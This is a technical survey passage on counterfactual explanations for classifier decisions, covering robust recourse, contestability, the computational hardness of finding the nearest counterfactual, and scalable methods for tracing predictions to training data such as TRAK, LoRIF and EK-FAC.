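| T:Rex | 94% (2.47) | 90% (4.18) | 94% (4.18) |
| ROAR | 86% (1.86) | 40% (1.86) | 31% (1.86) |
| PROPLACE | 48% (2.01) | 19% (2.01) | 8% (2.01) |

Recommendations from ROAR and PROPLACE require less change than ElliCE's but fail more often. ElliCE's advantage in robustness over the best competing method varied by dataset. On German credit data, two other methods were almost as robust. On a larger credit dataset, one of these two matched or nearly matched ElliCE's robustness but took 242 seconds, compared with 1.8 for ElliCE.

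### When several models vote

A bank may also run several models and follow the majority. Jiang, Rago and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Ensembling for Robust Recourse under Model Multiplicity*, assume that each model supplies one counterfactual and ask which ones the bank should offer. Offering the counterfactuals from all the majority models hardly ever worked, because at least one of them nearly always failed to change another majority model's decision. Keeping only the counterfactuals that worked on every majority model left none to offer in up to 70% of cases.

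Their alternative chooses the decision and the advice together by treating models and counterfactuals as arguments in a debate. Two models attack each other if they give the applicant different decisions. A model and a counterfactual attack each other if the counterfactual doesn't change that model's decision. Each model and its own counterfactual support each other. The bank can also give some models priority, so that lower-priority arguments can't attack higher-priority ones. The program then selects the largest group of arguments that has no internal conflicts and can counter every attack from outside.

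The selected models' counterfactuals are always valid for one another, but these models may be a minority. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, three models give one answer and two give the other. Some counterfactuals from the three are invalid for others in that group, and when more accurate models have priority, the method selects the two. In a loan decision, an applicant could be approved because the models that predicted refusal disagreed about which changes would lead to approval, which is a strange reason to lend money even if it rarely does harm.

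In tests with groups of 10 to 30 small neural networks, accuracy usually stayed close to that of majority voting. The largest loss was on credit data with 30 models, where accuracy fell from 70.9% to 68.2%. Giving priority to the more accurate models raised it to 71.0%.

### Properties that cannot all hold

*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) shows that some reasonable requirements for counterfactuals contradict one another, so a list of them all cannot single out one right kind. The paper defines nine properties and identifies seven combinations that no method can satisfy for every classifier and input. Apart from these combinations and the cases where one property implies another, every selection of properties is achievable.

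One set of requirements that no explanation method can always meet is that every case has an explanation, that the explanation contains only values the case doesn't already have, and that those values guarantee a different class whatever the other features are. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" only when exactly one of two switches is on. In the case to be explained, both are off, so the answer is "no". Turning on either switch changes the answer to "yes" only if the other stays off, and turning on both gives "no" again. So no set of new values guarantees a different class.

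A method also can't always give everyone in a class the same non-empty explanation while ensuring that it contains only values that are new to each person. A shared explanation may therefore include values that some people already have.

Amgoud and Cooper find that the properties distinguish five types of counterfactual. They illustrate these types with a classifier that chooses an outing from the weather and a friend's favourite activity. It chooses the beach in hot weather, the mountains for a climber in mild weather or a skier in freezing weather, and the cinema otherwise.

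| Type | What it gives | Example | Always exists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | Values that every case in the class shares | Hot weather, for the beach | No |
| Local necessary | Values of this case whose replacement, by anything else, changes the class | Mild weather, for the climber sent to the mountains | No |
| Global sufficient | Values that rule out the class in every case | Hot weather, against the mountains | Yes |
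| Sceptical sufficient | The same, but only values that this case lacks | Hot weather, for the climber in mild weather | No |
| Credulous sufficient | New values that change the class if everything else stays the same | Skiing, for the reader in freezing weather | Yes |

Nearly all existing methods, including those that minimise a distance, produce the credulous type, which always exists but guarantees the least. For example, the reader who takes up skiing goes to the mountains only if the weather stays freezing, since a skier in mild weather is sent to the cinema. Amgoud and Cooper argue that necessary reasons, when they exist, suit people better because they are short and don't list every alternative value. They base this on earlier research into what people prefer, not on a test of the five types.

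### Choosing a convenient explanation

A bank whose rule used race could truthfully explain a refusal by mentioning only the applicant's savings, just as some explanations of the law-school model left race out. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue that this seriously weakens counterfactuals as a means of contesting decisions. They use "contestability" to mean giving people information on which they can base a demand that a decision be revoked. An organisation advising someone on their next application is assumed to be cooperating with them, but a challenge to the last decision makes the two sides opponents and gives the organisation a motive to pick the least damaging explanation. Other philosophers have called this "explanation hacking". The EU court's ruling in case C-203/22 leaves room for it because the ruling doesn't specify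 which variation in the data an organisation should report.

Always requiring the nearest counterfactual wouldn't solve the problem. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a job applicant, Kenji, is rejected. The smallest change that would have got him hired is one more year of experience, but he would also have been hired if he were white. Huang and Grote argue that he may still rely on the second fact, because race is not an admissible reason and any measure of "smallest" is open to dispute. They add that the decision's dependence on race must be robust enough to justify a review.

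Testing each inadmissible feature separately can also miss a combination that changes the decision. A rejected candidate might still have been rejected if she were white, and still rejected if she were a man, but hired if she were a white man. With *k* such features, each with one alternative value, there are 2ᵏ − 1 combinations to check, which is 3 for two features and 1,023 for ten.

An organisation can also tamper with the model itself. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), by Dylan Slack and colleagues, describes models trained to look fair to an auditor who compares how large a change members of each group need to get a better outcome. But after slightly perturbing the input, the counterfactual search finds that much smaller changes are enough for members of a favoured group. On loan and violent-crime data, the changes needed were up to 20 times smaller for some groups.

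This deception depends on a search that misses nearer counterfactuals. If recourse is measured by distance, the true distance to the boundary can't fall by more than the distance the input moves. So if a tiny change to the input cuts the reported distance to a twentieth, the first search must have missed a much nearer counterfactual. Where an exact solver is feasible, it would find that counterfactual. Rerunning an ordinary search from slightly altered inputs would at least raise suspicion.

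### Several true explanations

Having several explanations for one decision doesn't by itself make them unreliable. "Savings of £40,000 would have been enough" and "an income of £56,667 would have been enough" are both true of the bank's rule. They conflict only if someone presents one as the sole reason for the refusal. Likewise, the fact about race remains true even though Kenji also lacked experience. The objection is therefore that the organisation controls which true explanations people hear.

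Disagreement between models is different, because a statement about savings can be true of one model and false of another. Someone planning a new application needs advice that will still hold under the next model, while contesting a past decision requires only the facts about the model that made it. A refused applicant could also object that an equally accurate model would have approved the loan, and no counterfactual for the bank's model would reveal that.

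Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model several questions of their own. Kenji could ask about race directly instead of waiting for the employer to mention it. People also know things about themselves that the organisation doesn't. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, whose low scores on personality tests led to job rejections and a discrimination lawsuit. Behm had bipolar disorder, but earlier job reports showed that it hadn't affected his work. A counterfactual about the test score gives grounds for a challenge only when combined with those facts.

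The number of questions has to be limited, partly because repeated queries can reveal how the model works. People may waste them, since someone can know their circumstances well without knowing which ones matter to the decision. Huang and Grote therefore suggest providing case workers with legal, statistical and subject knowledge, and publishing which features the model relies on most. They accept that this makes counterfactuals much more expensive than their supporters hoped. For simple data errors, such as a wrongly recorded debt, they recommend showing applicants their records and asking whether the records are correct.

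## Why the closest counterfactual can be infeasible to compute

An organisation can withhold the nearest counterfactual, but it may also be unable to find it. For some classifiers, a fast algorithm always finds the nearest counterfactual. For others, including neural networks and ensembles of decision trees, no known algorithm is fast in every case, and there are strong reasons to think none exists.

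Complexity theorists study a yes-or-no version of the search. Given a classifier, an input and a number *k*, does any change of cost at most *k* alter the output? In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) pose this minimum-change problem for binary features, where each changed feature costs 1. Anyone who can find the closest counterfactual can answer the question for every *k*, so finding it is at least as hard as answering the question.

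### P, NP and NP-hardness

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as *n*³. NP is the class of problems where every "yes" has a proof that a program can check in polynomial time. The minimum-change problem is in NP for any classifier that runs quickly, because the changed input serves as the proof, and a program can check it by counting the changes and running the classifier once. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, in which case no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. Even for *n* = 100, the gap between polynomial and exponential growth is large, since *n*³ is a million and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

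### Easy and hard classifiers

With a single linear classifier and yes-or-no features, the program works out how far each possible change would move the score towards the boundary, makes the *k* most effective changes, and runs the classifier. If the output stays the same, no other set of *k* changes can alter it. The lender with 20 conditions had 184,756 equally near counterfactuals for one applicant, but having so many doesn't make it hard to find one, and this procedure does so at once.

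For a decision tree, the program works upwards from the leaves. It assigns 0 to each leaf with a different class and treats leaves with the present class as unreachable. At each question, it adds 1 to the number for the branch that the input doesn't take, then keeps the smaller of the two branches' numbers. The number at the top is the size of the smallest change that gives a different class.

Artelt and colleagues collected the known results for other classifiers, most of them for yes-or-no features.

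| Classifier | Finding the closest counterfactual |
|---|---|
| One linear classifier | Polynomial time |
| One decision tree | Polynomial time |
| Ensemble of linear classifiers | NP-complete |
| Trees whose outputs are added up | NP-hard |
| ReLU network, alone or in an ensemble | NP-complete |
| Nearest neighbours, straight-line distance | Polynomial time |
| Nearest neighbours, sum of the changes | NP-complete |
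| Nearest neighbours, yes-or-no features | NP-complete |

Finding the closest counterfactual can be easy for individual classifiers but hard for their combination. A tree with eight leaves gives the program eight cases to consider, but 50 such trees have up to 8⁵⁰, or about 10⁴⁵, combinations of leaves. A change that moves one tree towards approval may move another away from it.

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives an input the majority class among a fixed number of the closest training examples. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2025) shows why the distance measure matters for finding the closest counterfactual. In straight-line distance, the points equally far from two examples form a flat surface, so each class occupies a collection of flat-sided regions. A program can find the nearest point in each region of the other class and keep the closest of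 these. If distance is the sum of the changes to each feature, the surface between two examples bends and this method no longer works. Even with straight-line distance, the running time grows steeply with the number of neighbours that vote.

Extra requirements on the counterfactual can make an easy problem hard. According to Artelt and colleagues, finding the closest plausible counterfactual is NP-complete even for a single linear classifier if a ReLU network determines which inputs are plausible. They found no complexity results for causal counterfactuals and call this gap "alarming" because people who receive recourse need advice that accounts for cause and effect.

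### A formula inside a network

Researchers prove that a problem is NP-hard by a reduction, which translates a problem already known to be NP-hard into the new one. A common starting point is 3-SAT. Its input is a formula made of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or", and the question is whether some choice of yes or no for the variables makes every clause true. For example:

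(x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (x₁ or not x₂ or x₃)

Write 1 for yes and 0 for no. A network can test this formula with one ReLU per clause:

u₁ = max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

u₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

u₃ = max(0, x₂ − x₁ − x₃)

Each unit outputs 0 if its clause is true and 1 if it is false. The network approves an input when the three outputs sum to 0 and refuses it otherwise. It refuses (0, 0, 0) because the first clause is false. Changing x₁ alone makes the first clause true but the second false, and changing x₂ alone makes the third false. Changing x₃ alone makes all three true, so (0, 0, 1) is the nearest counterfactual.

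The same translation works for any 3-SAT formula and needs only one unit per clause. If the network rejects the all-zero input, some change to that input leads to approval exactly when some assignment makes the formula true. A fast algorithm for the minimum-change problem would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly. Artelt and colleagues' proof uses a slightly more elaborate network of this kind.

In this construction, finding any counterfactual is hard, however distant, but a bank usually has approved applications on file, and each of them is a valid counterfactual. Barceló and colleagues' 2020 proof is closer to the bank's situation. It starts from the vertex cover problem, which is like choosing the fewest junctions on a street map so that every street has a chosen junction at one or both ends. The formula has one variable per junction and one clause per street, "this end or that end". Setting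 every variable to 1 makes the formula true, so a counterfactual is always available, but finding the nearest one is still NP-complete.

The street-map network in this proof is monotonic, meaning that raising a feature never lowers the output. Artelt and colleagues' survey lists the problem as solvable in polynomial time for monotonic classifiers, an entry the table above leaves out. Given this proof, unless P equals NP, that entry can hold only for finding a change with no unnecessary parts, which is easier than finding the smallest change.

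### The smallest adversarial change

When changes are too small to alter the true label, the smallest change that fools the classifier also produces the nearest counterfactual. So in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) ask almost the same question as Barceló and colleagues, which is whether the network gives a positive score to any input within distance *r*. An attacker hopes to find such an input, while someone verifying robustness needs to show that none exists. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks.

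One successful attack proves that a counterfactual exists within a given distance, but proving that none exists requires ruling out every input within that distance. If we knew which ReLUs output 0, the network would be linear and the search would be easy. With 300 undecided ReLUs, there can be up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations.

Weng and colleagues avoid these combinations by bounding each undecided unit's output between two parallel lines. For instance, if the unit's input *y* lies between −1 and 1, its output lies between *y*/2 and (*y* + 1)/2. They carry these lines through the network to get limits on the final score, then use those limits to calculate a distance within which the class cannot change. On small networks, this guaranteed distance was a third to a half of the exact radius, and the program found it more than 10,000 times faster than an exact solver found the radius.

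### How close an approximation can come

An applicant might accept a counterfactual slightly further away than the nearest one. For some NP-hard problems, fast algorithms can guarantee a nearly optimal answer. Weng and colleagues studied this question for ReLU networks, measuring distance as the sum of the absolute changes to the inputs. They proved that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to estimate the smallest change within a factor of about ln *n*, where *n* is the number of units. For 1,000 units, that factor is about 7.

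The argument starts from set cover, the problem of choosing the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list. The network has one input per set and one hidden unit per item. A hidden unit switches on when a chosen set contains its item, and the output switches on when every item is covered. The number of inputs changed equals the number of sets chosen, so the known limit on approximating set cover also applies to approximating the distance to the closest counterfactual. The argument extends to features that can take any value if the network ignores inputs that are only partly switched on.

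Artelt and colleagues' new theorem has a much larger factor. It concerns Wachter and colleagues' penalty form, with λ multiplying the distance:

minimise (h(x′) − y′)² + λ × d(x, x′)

Here *h* is a model that outputs a number and *y′* is the target. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a value within a factor of 2^p(n) of the smallest, for any polynomial *p*. The theorem holds for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, additive trees and nearest-neighbour models, all with binary features.

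The example formula shows where this factor comes from. Multiply the units' outputs by 1,000, so that *h* is 0 if every clause is true and at least 1,000 otherwise. Set the target to 0 and λ to 1, and let the distance be the number of changes. The input (0, 0, 1) then has a value of 1, while any input that leaves a clause false has a value of at least 1,000,000. An algorithm that guaranteed a value within a factor of 100,000 of the best would therefore have to find an input that makes the formula true. Multiplying by a million instead of 1,000 raises the minimum penalty to a trillion, but the multiplier only grows from ten binary digits to twenty. The proof can therefore make the gap exceed any factor of the stated kind with little increase in the network's size.

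So the exponential factor comes from the penalty for missing the target. With *d* yes-or-no features, every counterfactual changes between 1 and *d* of them, so any valid one is at most *d* times as far away as the nearest, not exponentially further.

The factor also depends on the best value being small compared with the penalty. Adding 1,000,000 to every value in the example would leave the ranking of the inputs unchanged, but the ratio of the best invalid input's value to the best valid input's value would fall from a million to about two. If the model's output were a probability between 0 and 1, the squared error could not exceed 1, so the proof would need a tiny λ to create the same gap.

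Artelt and colleagues' theorem is correct, but it is best understood as showing that finding any valid counterfactual can be infeasible. Weng and colleagues' logarithmic bound is more relevant to what an applicant would experience, even though it looks weaker, because it limits how well an algorithm can approximate the distance to the closest counterfactual. Artelt and colleagues' result matters most when no valid counterfactual is known. A bank with many approved customers can still be in that position if all of them differ from the applicant in age or another feature the applicant can't change.

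### What the proofs assume

The hardness results in the table and both limits on approximation assume only that P ≠ NP, which was still an open question in December 2026. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) calls it the year's most important result in the field so far. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that researchers have regarded it as a "warmup" for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s.

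One result relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which stated that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT grows at least as fast as 2 to the power of some fixed fraction of the number of variables. Weng and colleagues used it to argue that even certain algorithms slower than polynomial time could not achieve their logarithmic factor. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, and so did Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). That corollary has therefore lost its support, although nobody has shown that it is false. The main theorem is unaffected.

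Two more precise results depend on other unproved assumptions. Barceló and colleagues argue that the steep growth with the number of voting neighbours is unavoidable, and the 2020 paper argues that the minimum-change problem is harder for certain 36-layer networks than for 6-layer ones. The refutation removes one reason to believe the assumption behind the first result but doesn't disprove it.

The refutation also doesn't help anyone compute a counterfactual. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every possibility unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could hold.

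### Worst cases and ordinary ones

If P differs from NP, NP-hardness means that no fast algorithm succeeds on every classifier and input. The proofs use networks designed to contain a difficult formula, and a network trained on loan records may not contain one. In the 2026 experiment on small networks and tree ensembles, exact solvers handled every prediction, but they searched for changes with no unnecessary parts rather than the smallest changes. For one-nearest-neighbour classifiers, Barceló and colleagues' solvers handled hundreds of features and thousands of examples in under two minutes, even in the NP-hard cases.

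The difficulty of the search also depends on how many features have to change. An explanation that changes more than a few is hard to use, and a program can often check all the shorter ones. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are only 1,350 ways to change up to three of them. But in one of Barceló and colleagues' image examples, turning a handwritten 4 into a 9 took changes to 13 of 784 black-or-white pixels, which can be chosen in about 6 × 10²⁷ ways. Their solver has to rule out most of these without testing them one by one.

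The nearest-neighbour results show that continuous features such as income don't always make the problem easier. Artelt and colleagues describe this area as largely unexplored, so for many gradient methods it is unclear how close their counterfactuals come to the nearest one. Artelt and colleagues recommend studying average cases and aiming for reasonably good counterfactuals instead of the best.

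Even when no algorithm can guarantee a good approximation in advance, a program can sometimes verify one afterwards. Suppose a search finds that the refused applicant could get the loan by raising savings alone, at a straight-line distance of 2. If a robustness checker then proves that no change smaller than 1.6 would get the loan approved, this counterfactual is at most 25% further away than the closest one. For a large network, the checker may fail to prove a useful bound, and the bank then knows that it has no guarantee.

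### Consequences for a duty to explain

These results don't excuse an organisation from explaining its decisions. The EU court's ruling in CK's case doesn't require the closest counterfactual, and checking that a counterfactual is valid takes only one run of the classifier. Running it again with one changed feature restored to its original value shows whether the applicant could leave that feature as it was, so this check takes one more run per changed feature.

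A law that required the closest counterfactual would be much more demanding, because for large networks an organisation might be unable to comply and a regulator might be unable to check. Artelt and colleagues conclude that whether such classifiers are acceptable depends on the application. Where people need an exact explanation, an organisation may have to use a classifier for which it is feasible to compute one, such as a single decision tree. That seems reasonable for some high-stakes decisions, though it may reduce accuracy.

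An organisation could also use the theory as an excuse for not finding the closest counterfactual. The problem is NP-hard for tree ensembles in general, but this is no evidence that it is infeasible for one bank's ensemble and one applicant. A bank that claims it is infeasible should have to show that it ran an exact solver on its own model, and report how long the solver ran and the closest counterfactual it found.

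## Tracing decisions to training data when the dataset is large

An engineer can measure a training example's influence by removing the example and training the model again. A large model has too many training examples to do this for each one, and too many parameters to store even one number for each pair. This work doesn't grow exponentially, unlike the number of possible changes in a search for the closest counterfactual, which can make that search infeasible.

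### What an exact answer would cost

*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) traces the predictions of GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019, back to about 233,000 passages from Wikipedia. The model is a classifier whose classes are the entries in a fixed vocabulary of words and word fragments. Given a stretch of text, it scores each entry and predicts the one with the highest score. The true label is the entry that came next in the text.

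Retraining without each passage in turn would take 233,000 runs, or nearly 27 years at an hour each. The influence function avoids these runs but needs the inverse of the Hessian, which has an entry for every pair of parameters. Its roughly 1.5 × 10¹⁶ entries would take up 31 petabytes at two bytes each. According to Zhu and Cangelosi, the computation needed to invert a Hessian grows with the cube of the number of parameters. A processor that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 60 years to invert this one.

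The formula also requires the gradient of every training example. Storing them all would take 58 terabytes, which is possible, but the program would have to read the whole store to answer a question. At 5 gigabytes a second, that would take more than three hours.

Small models avoid these problems. A logistic regression with 127 features, like Koh and Liang's hospital model, has a Hessian of about 16,000 entries, which a laptop can invert almost instantly. Many banks could therefore compute influence without the approximations described below.

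### Searching for the nearest example of another class

Finding the nearest training example that the classifier puts in another class takes much less computation, because it requires neither retraining nor a Hessian. If an image network represents each picture as 512 numbers, comparing one picture with 1.2 million others takes about 600 million multiplications, which a computer can do in well under a second. With a billion pictures, each comparison takes about 500 billion multiplications, which becomes a heavy load if many people ask for explanations.

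An approximate nearest-neighbour index skips most of the comparisons. One kind sorts the billion pictures into 100,000 clusters in advance. The program compares the new picture with the 100,000 cluster centres, then with the pictures in the 20 closest clusters. If each cluster holds 10,000 pictures, that makes 300,000 comparisons instead of a billion. Another kind links each picture to some of its neighbours, and the search follows these links as long as they lead to pictures closer to the new one.

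Either index can miss the nearest picture, for example when that picture lies just inside a cluster that the program skipped. The picture found instead is still a valid counterfactual, but it is further away than necessary. The index must cover each predicted class separately, so the engineer has to sort the pictures again whenever the classifier changes.

The same kind of search can speed up influence calculations. Zhu and Cangelosi describe FastIF, a method that first selects the training examples most similar to the input and computes influence only for those. It loses little accuracy in the reported tests, but it can't find influential examples that are unlike the input, such as the film review that changed a prediction despite having little in common with the review being classified.

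### Comparing gradients

The cheapest estimate of influence leaves out the Hessian. Suppose training takes one small step of size η on an example *z*. The parameters move by −η∇ℓ(z), so the loss on the input *x* changes by approximately:

−η ∇ℓ(x) · ∇ℓ(z)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on *z* also reduces the loss on *x*. The TracIn method adds up these effects over training, while simpler versions compare the gradients once, in the finished model.

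Leaving out the Hessian can reverse the ranking of training records. Suppose a model has two parameters, and its average loss curves 100 times as steeply along the first as along the second. The input's gradient is (1, 1), record A's is (10, 0) and record B's is (0, 1). Gradient similarity gives A a score of 10 and B a score of 1. The influence function divides each parameter's contribution by its curvature, 100 for the first and 1 for the second, so A scores 0.1 and B scores 1.

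### Random projection

Random projection shortens the gradients. The program draws *k* lists of random numbers, each as long as a gradient, and keeps only each gradient's inner products with those lists. William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved in 1984 that, with enough lists, the shortened vectors have nearly the same inner products with one another as the originals, apart from a constant factor. The Hessian also shrinks, to *k* rows and *k* columns.

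Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, built a widely used method on this idea. It has five steps:

1. Treat the trained network as linear in its parameters. It then behaves like a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients.
2. Shorten the gradients by random projection.
3. Apply the influence formula for logistic regression.
4. Repeat this for several networks, each trained on a random part of the data, and average the results.
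5. Move every score towards zero by a fixed amount and set the smallest to zero, since a prediction usually depends on few examples.

For a classifier with many classes, TRAK uses the score log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability the classifier gives the correct class. This avoids a separate calculation for every pair of classes. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has 1,000 classes and therefore about half a million pairs. But the result explains the correct class against all the others together, whereas a counterfactual explanation uses one specific alternative.

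To test such scores, Park and colleagues trained networks on 100 random halves of the training data. For each half, they summed the scores of its examples and used the total to predict the network's output on a test input. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual outputs. On image and text classifiers, TRAK's scores were about as accurate as those of datamodels, a method that fits scores to the results of many thousands of training runs. TRAK required on average less than a hundredth of the computation.

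*Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) reports that keeping more numbers in each shortened gradient gives better scores but takes more time. For ImageNet, it used 15,360 numbers per photograph, which comes to 37 gigabytes for 1.2 million photographs at two bytes per number.

Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) prove in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* that treating the network as linear can cause errors as large as the influence itself, so TRAK's exact ranking of examples is unreliable. Strongly influential examples still stand out from unrelated ones unless the projection has too few dimensions. In a simulated classifier with three classes and 200 parameters, the researchers compared the 5th percentile of influence among the influential examples with the 95th percentile among the unrelated ones. The first was 1.66 times the second by true influence, 1.11 times after projection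 to 100 dimensions, and 0.42 times after projection to 20, where the two groups overlapped.

Practical projections keep far less than a tenth of the gradient, yet they predicted the results of retraining well in Park and colleagues' tests. This is probably because the gradients of large networks vary mainly in a few directions. Tong and colleagues' main theorems also apply only to models with fewer parameters than training examples, which excludes many large networks.

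The random lists can themselves be too large to store. One layer of GPT-2 small has 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, so it has about 2.4 million weights. Reducing its gradient to 36,864 numbers by ordinary projection requires 87 billion random numbers. A method called LoGRA treats the gradient as a table with 3,072 rows and 768 columns, and shortens the columns and rows separately to get a table of 384 by 96. This requires only 1.25 million random numbers.

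### Factoring the curvature

Some methods keep the full gradients and simplify the Hessian instead. LiSSA never writes the Hessian down. It approximates the inverse by adding up a series, and each new term requires one calculation about as expensive as a gradient. For a single curvature *h* and step size α, the series is:

1/h = α × [1 + (1 − αh) + (1 − αh)² + …]

With *h* = 4 and α = 0.2, the first three totals are 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, close to the correct 0.25. But the same step size must be used in every direction, and in a direction with a curvature of 0.01, the series needs about 2,300 terms to come within 1% of the correct value. Networks have many such flat directions, so LiSSA is slow.

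EK-FAC uses the structure of a network's layers. The gradient of a layer's weights is a product of two lists: the layer's inputs, *a*, and the rates at which the loss changes with its outputs, *s*. The curvature therefore depends on averages of products of *a* and *s*. EK-FAC first assumes that *a* and *s* vary independently, so that it can average them separately:

average of (a aᵀ ⊗ s sᵀ) ≈ (average of a aᵀ) ⊗ (average of s sᵀ)

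The symbol ⊗ stands for the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one table by every entry of the other. For the GPT-2 layer above, the left side has 5.6 trillion entries, while the two tables on the right together have 10 million. Inverting the two small tables gives the inverse of the large one.

The independence assumption can be wrong. Suppose a layer has a single weight, and *a*² and *s*² are both 2 for half the examples and both 0 for the rest. The true average of their product is 2, but the product of their averages is 1. EK-FAC corrects for this with another pass over the data, in which it keeps the directions given by the two tables and measures the curvature along each one again. (K-FAC is the version without this correction.)

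Both versions replace the Hessian with a matrix that has no negative eigenvalues, then add a small positive constant, called damping, to its diagonal so that it can always be inverted. EK-FAC needs little storage, but it has to recompute the training gradients for each new batch of queries.

### Storing less of each gradient

LoRIF reduces the storage that LoGRA needs. Li and colleagues observe that a layer's gradient table is often close to the product of one column and one row, so LoRIF stores those instead. For the 384-by-96 table above, this means storing 480 numbers rather than 36,864. The approximation loses some information, so LoRIF uses part of the saved space for longer projections, which improve the scores more than storing extra columns and rows does.

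Longer projections make the Hessian larger. If LoRIF shortens the same layer's gradient to 147,456 numbers, the projected Hessian takes 87 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. LoRIF therefore measures the curvature only along the directions in which the training gradients vary most, and treats the curvature in every other direction as equal to the damping constant. If it keeps 4,096 directions, they take 2.4 gigabytes to store.

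The table compares the methods on GPT-2 small. Storage is in gibibytes (GiB), which are about 7% larger than gigabytes, and the time is for 487 test passages.

| Method | LDS | Storage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 0.06 | 575 GiB | 210 seconds |
| LoGRA, long projection | 0.31 | 575 GiB | 211 seconds |
| LoRIF, most detailed version | 0.34 | 511 GiB | 287 seconds |
| LoGRA, shorter projection | 0.21 | 144 GiB | 56 seconds |
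| LoRIF, one column and row | 0.21 | 17 GiB | 26 seconds |
| EK-FAC | 0.39 | 2 GiB | 20 hours |

Accounting for curvature matters, since gradient similarity scores far below LoGRA while using the same storage. EK-FAC is the most accurate method, but it is too slow for answering questions regularly.

Li and colleagues also tested LoRIF on language models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, using 3.8 million training examples for the larger one. Repeated retraining was infeasible, so they trained each model for one more step on the top-ranked examples and measured how much the probability of its original response rose. On the 7-billion-parameter model, LoRIF used about a twentieth of LoGRA's storage (81 GiB compared with 1,639) and produced a slightly smaller rise (0.50 percentage points compared with 0.55). With 647 GiB, LoRIF produced a rise of 0.99 points. On the 70-billion-parameter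 model, it produced a rise of 0.39 points compared with LoGRA's 0.18, and again used less storage.

These examples came from fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of a language model's training. LoRIF still has to compute every example's gradient once before it can trace any decision.

### What the scores estimate

The influence function assumes a bowl-shaped loss, which deep networks generally don't have. Samyadeep Basu, Phil Pope and Soheil Feizi showed in 2020 that the function's estimates for deep networks can differ considerably from the results of retraining. Zhu and Cangelosi attribute these differences to the irregular shape of the loss, the random starting parameters and the way training proceeds.

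Juhan Bae and colleagues argued in 2022 that the usual repairs, such as damping, change what influence scores estimate. The scores come closer to estimating how the existing network would change if someone adjusted it to fit one example less well while keeping its parameters and other predictions nearly the same. This helps in understanding the model in use, but an applicant can't use it to learn what the bank would have decided if a record had never existed.

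Trajectory-based methods follow the training run step by step and do not assume that the loss is bowl-shaped. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested these methods by leaving an example out of a single training step and repeating the rest of the run unchanged. Most such methods assume plain gradient descent, although engineers usually train networks with the AdamW optimiser. For a small digit classifier trained with AdamW, the correlation between estimated and true effects was 0.075 when the method assumed plain gradient descent and 0.205 when it assumed AdamW. With training steps a hundredth of the size, the correlations were 0.715 and 0.786. Matching the optimiser helps, but the size of the training steps matters at least as much, because the method treats each step as approximately linear and the errors accumulate.

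### When training is random

The random seed sets a network's starting parameters and the order of its training examples, so retraining once without a record isn't enough to tell whether a changed decision is due to the removal or to chance.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) defines influence as the change in the distribution of outputs over many training runs. Suppose an applicant's score follows a bell curve across runs, with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 2, and the bank approves any score of at least 0. The chance of approval is 31%. If removing one record raises the mean to −0.5, the chance increases to 40%. Removing another record might leave the mean at −1 but double the standard deviation, which also gives 40%. A method that measures only changes in the average score would detect the first record's influence but not the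 second's.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues found such records in practice. In a small regression task, removing one example moved the average prediction most, while removing another made the predictions vary much more between runs. They also identified handwritten digits whose removal changed the variance a lot but the mean only a little, and retraining confirmed this.

Detecting these effects directly takes many runs. The bank would need 128 runs with the record and 128 without it for a rise of 0.5 in the applicant's mean to equal twice the standard error of the difference. Li and colleagues used 50 pairs of runs for each of 50 removals from a task with 1,024 training examples. LoRIF's scores correlated at 0.40 with the measured effects, and LoGRA's at 0.36. Scores with correlations this size are informative about removals but can't show whether one particular record mattered.

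Accounting for randomness also better justifies the influence function. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that when training lasts long enough, the influence function approximates the result of following the training run step by step. Their proof doesn't require a bowl-shaped loss.

### Duplicates and groups

Exact copies of an example mask one another's influence, like the two support vectors at 3, and large datasets contain many of them. *Under the Influence* reports that removing repeated sentences from a collection of 341 million left only 163 million. If a model learned a fact from a repeated sentence, leave-one-out influence could fail to identify any of the copies as the source.

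TRAK reduces this problem by training its networks on random subsets of the data, some of which contain only one of the copies. But it still adds up individual scores, so, like the searches for flipping sets, it doesn't account for interactions between examples in a group.

### A test with known answers

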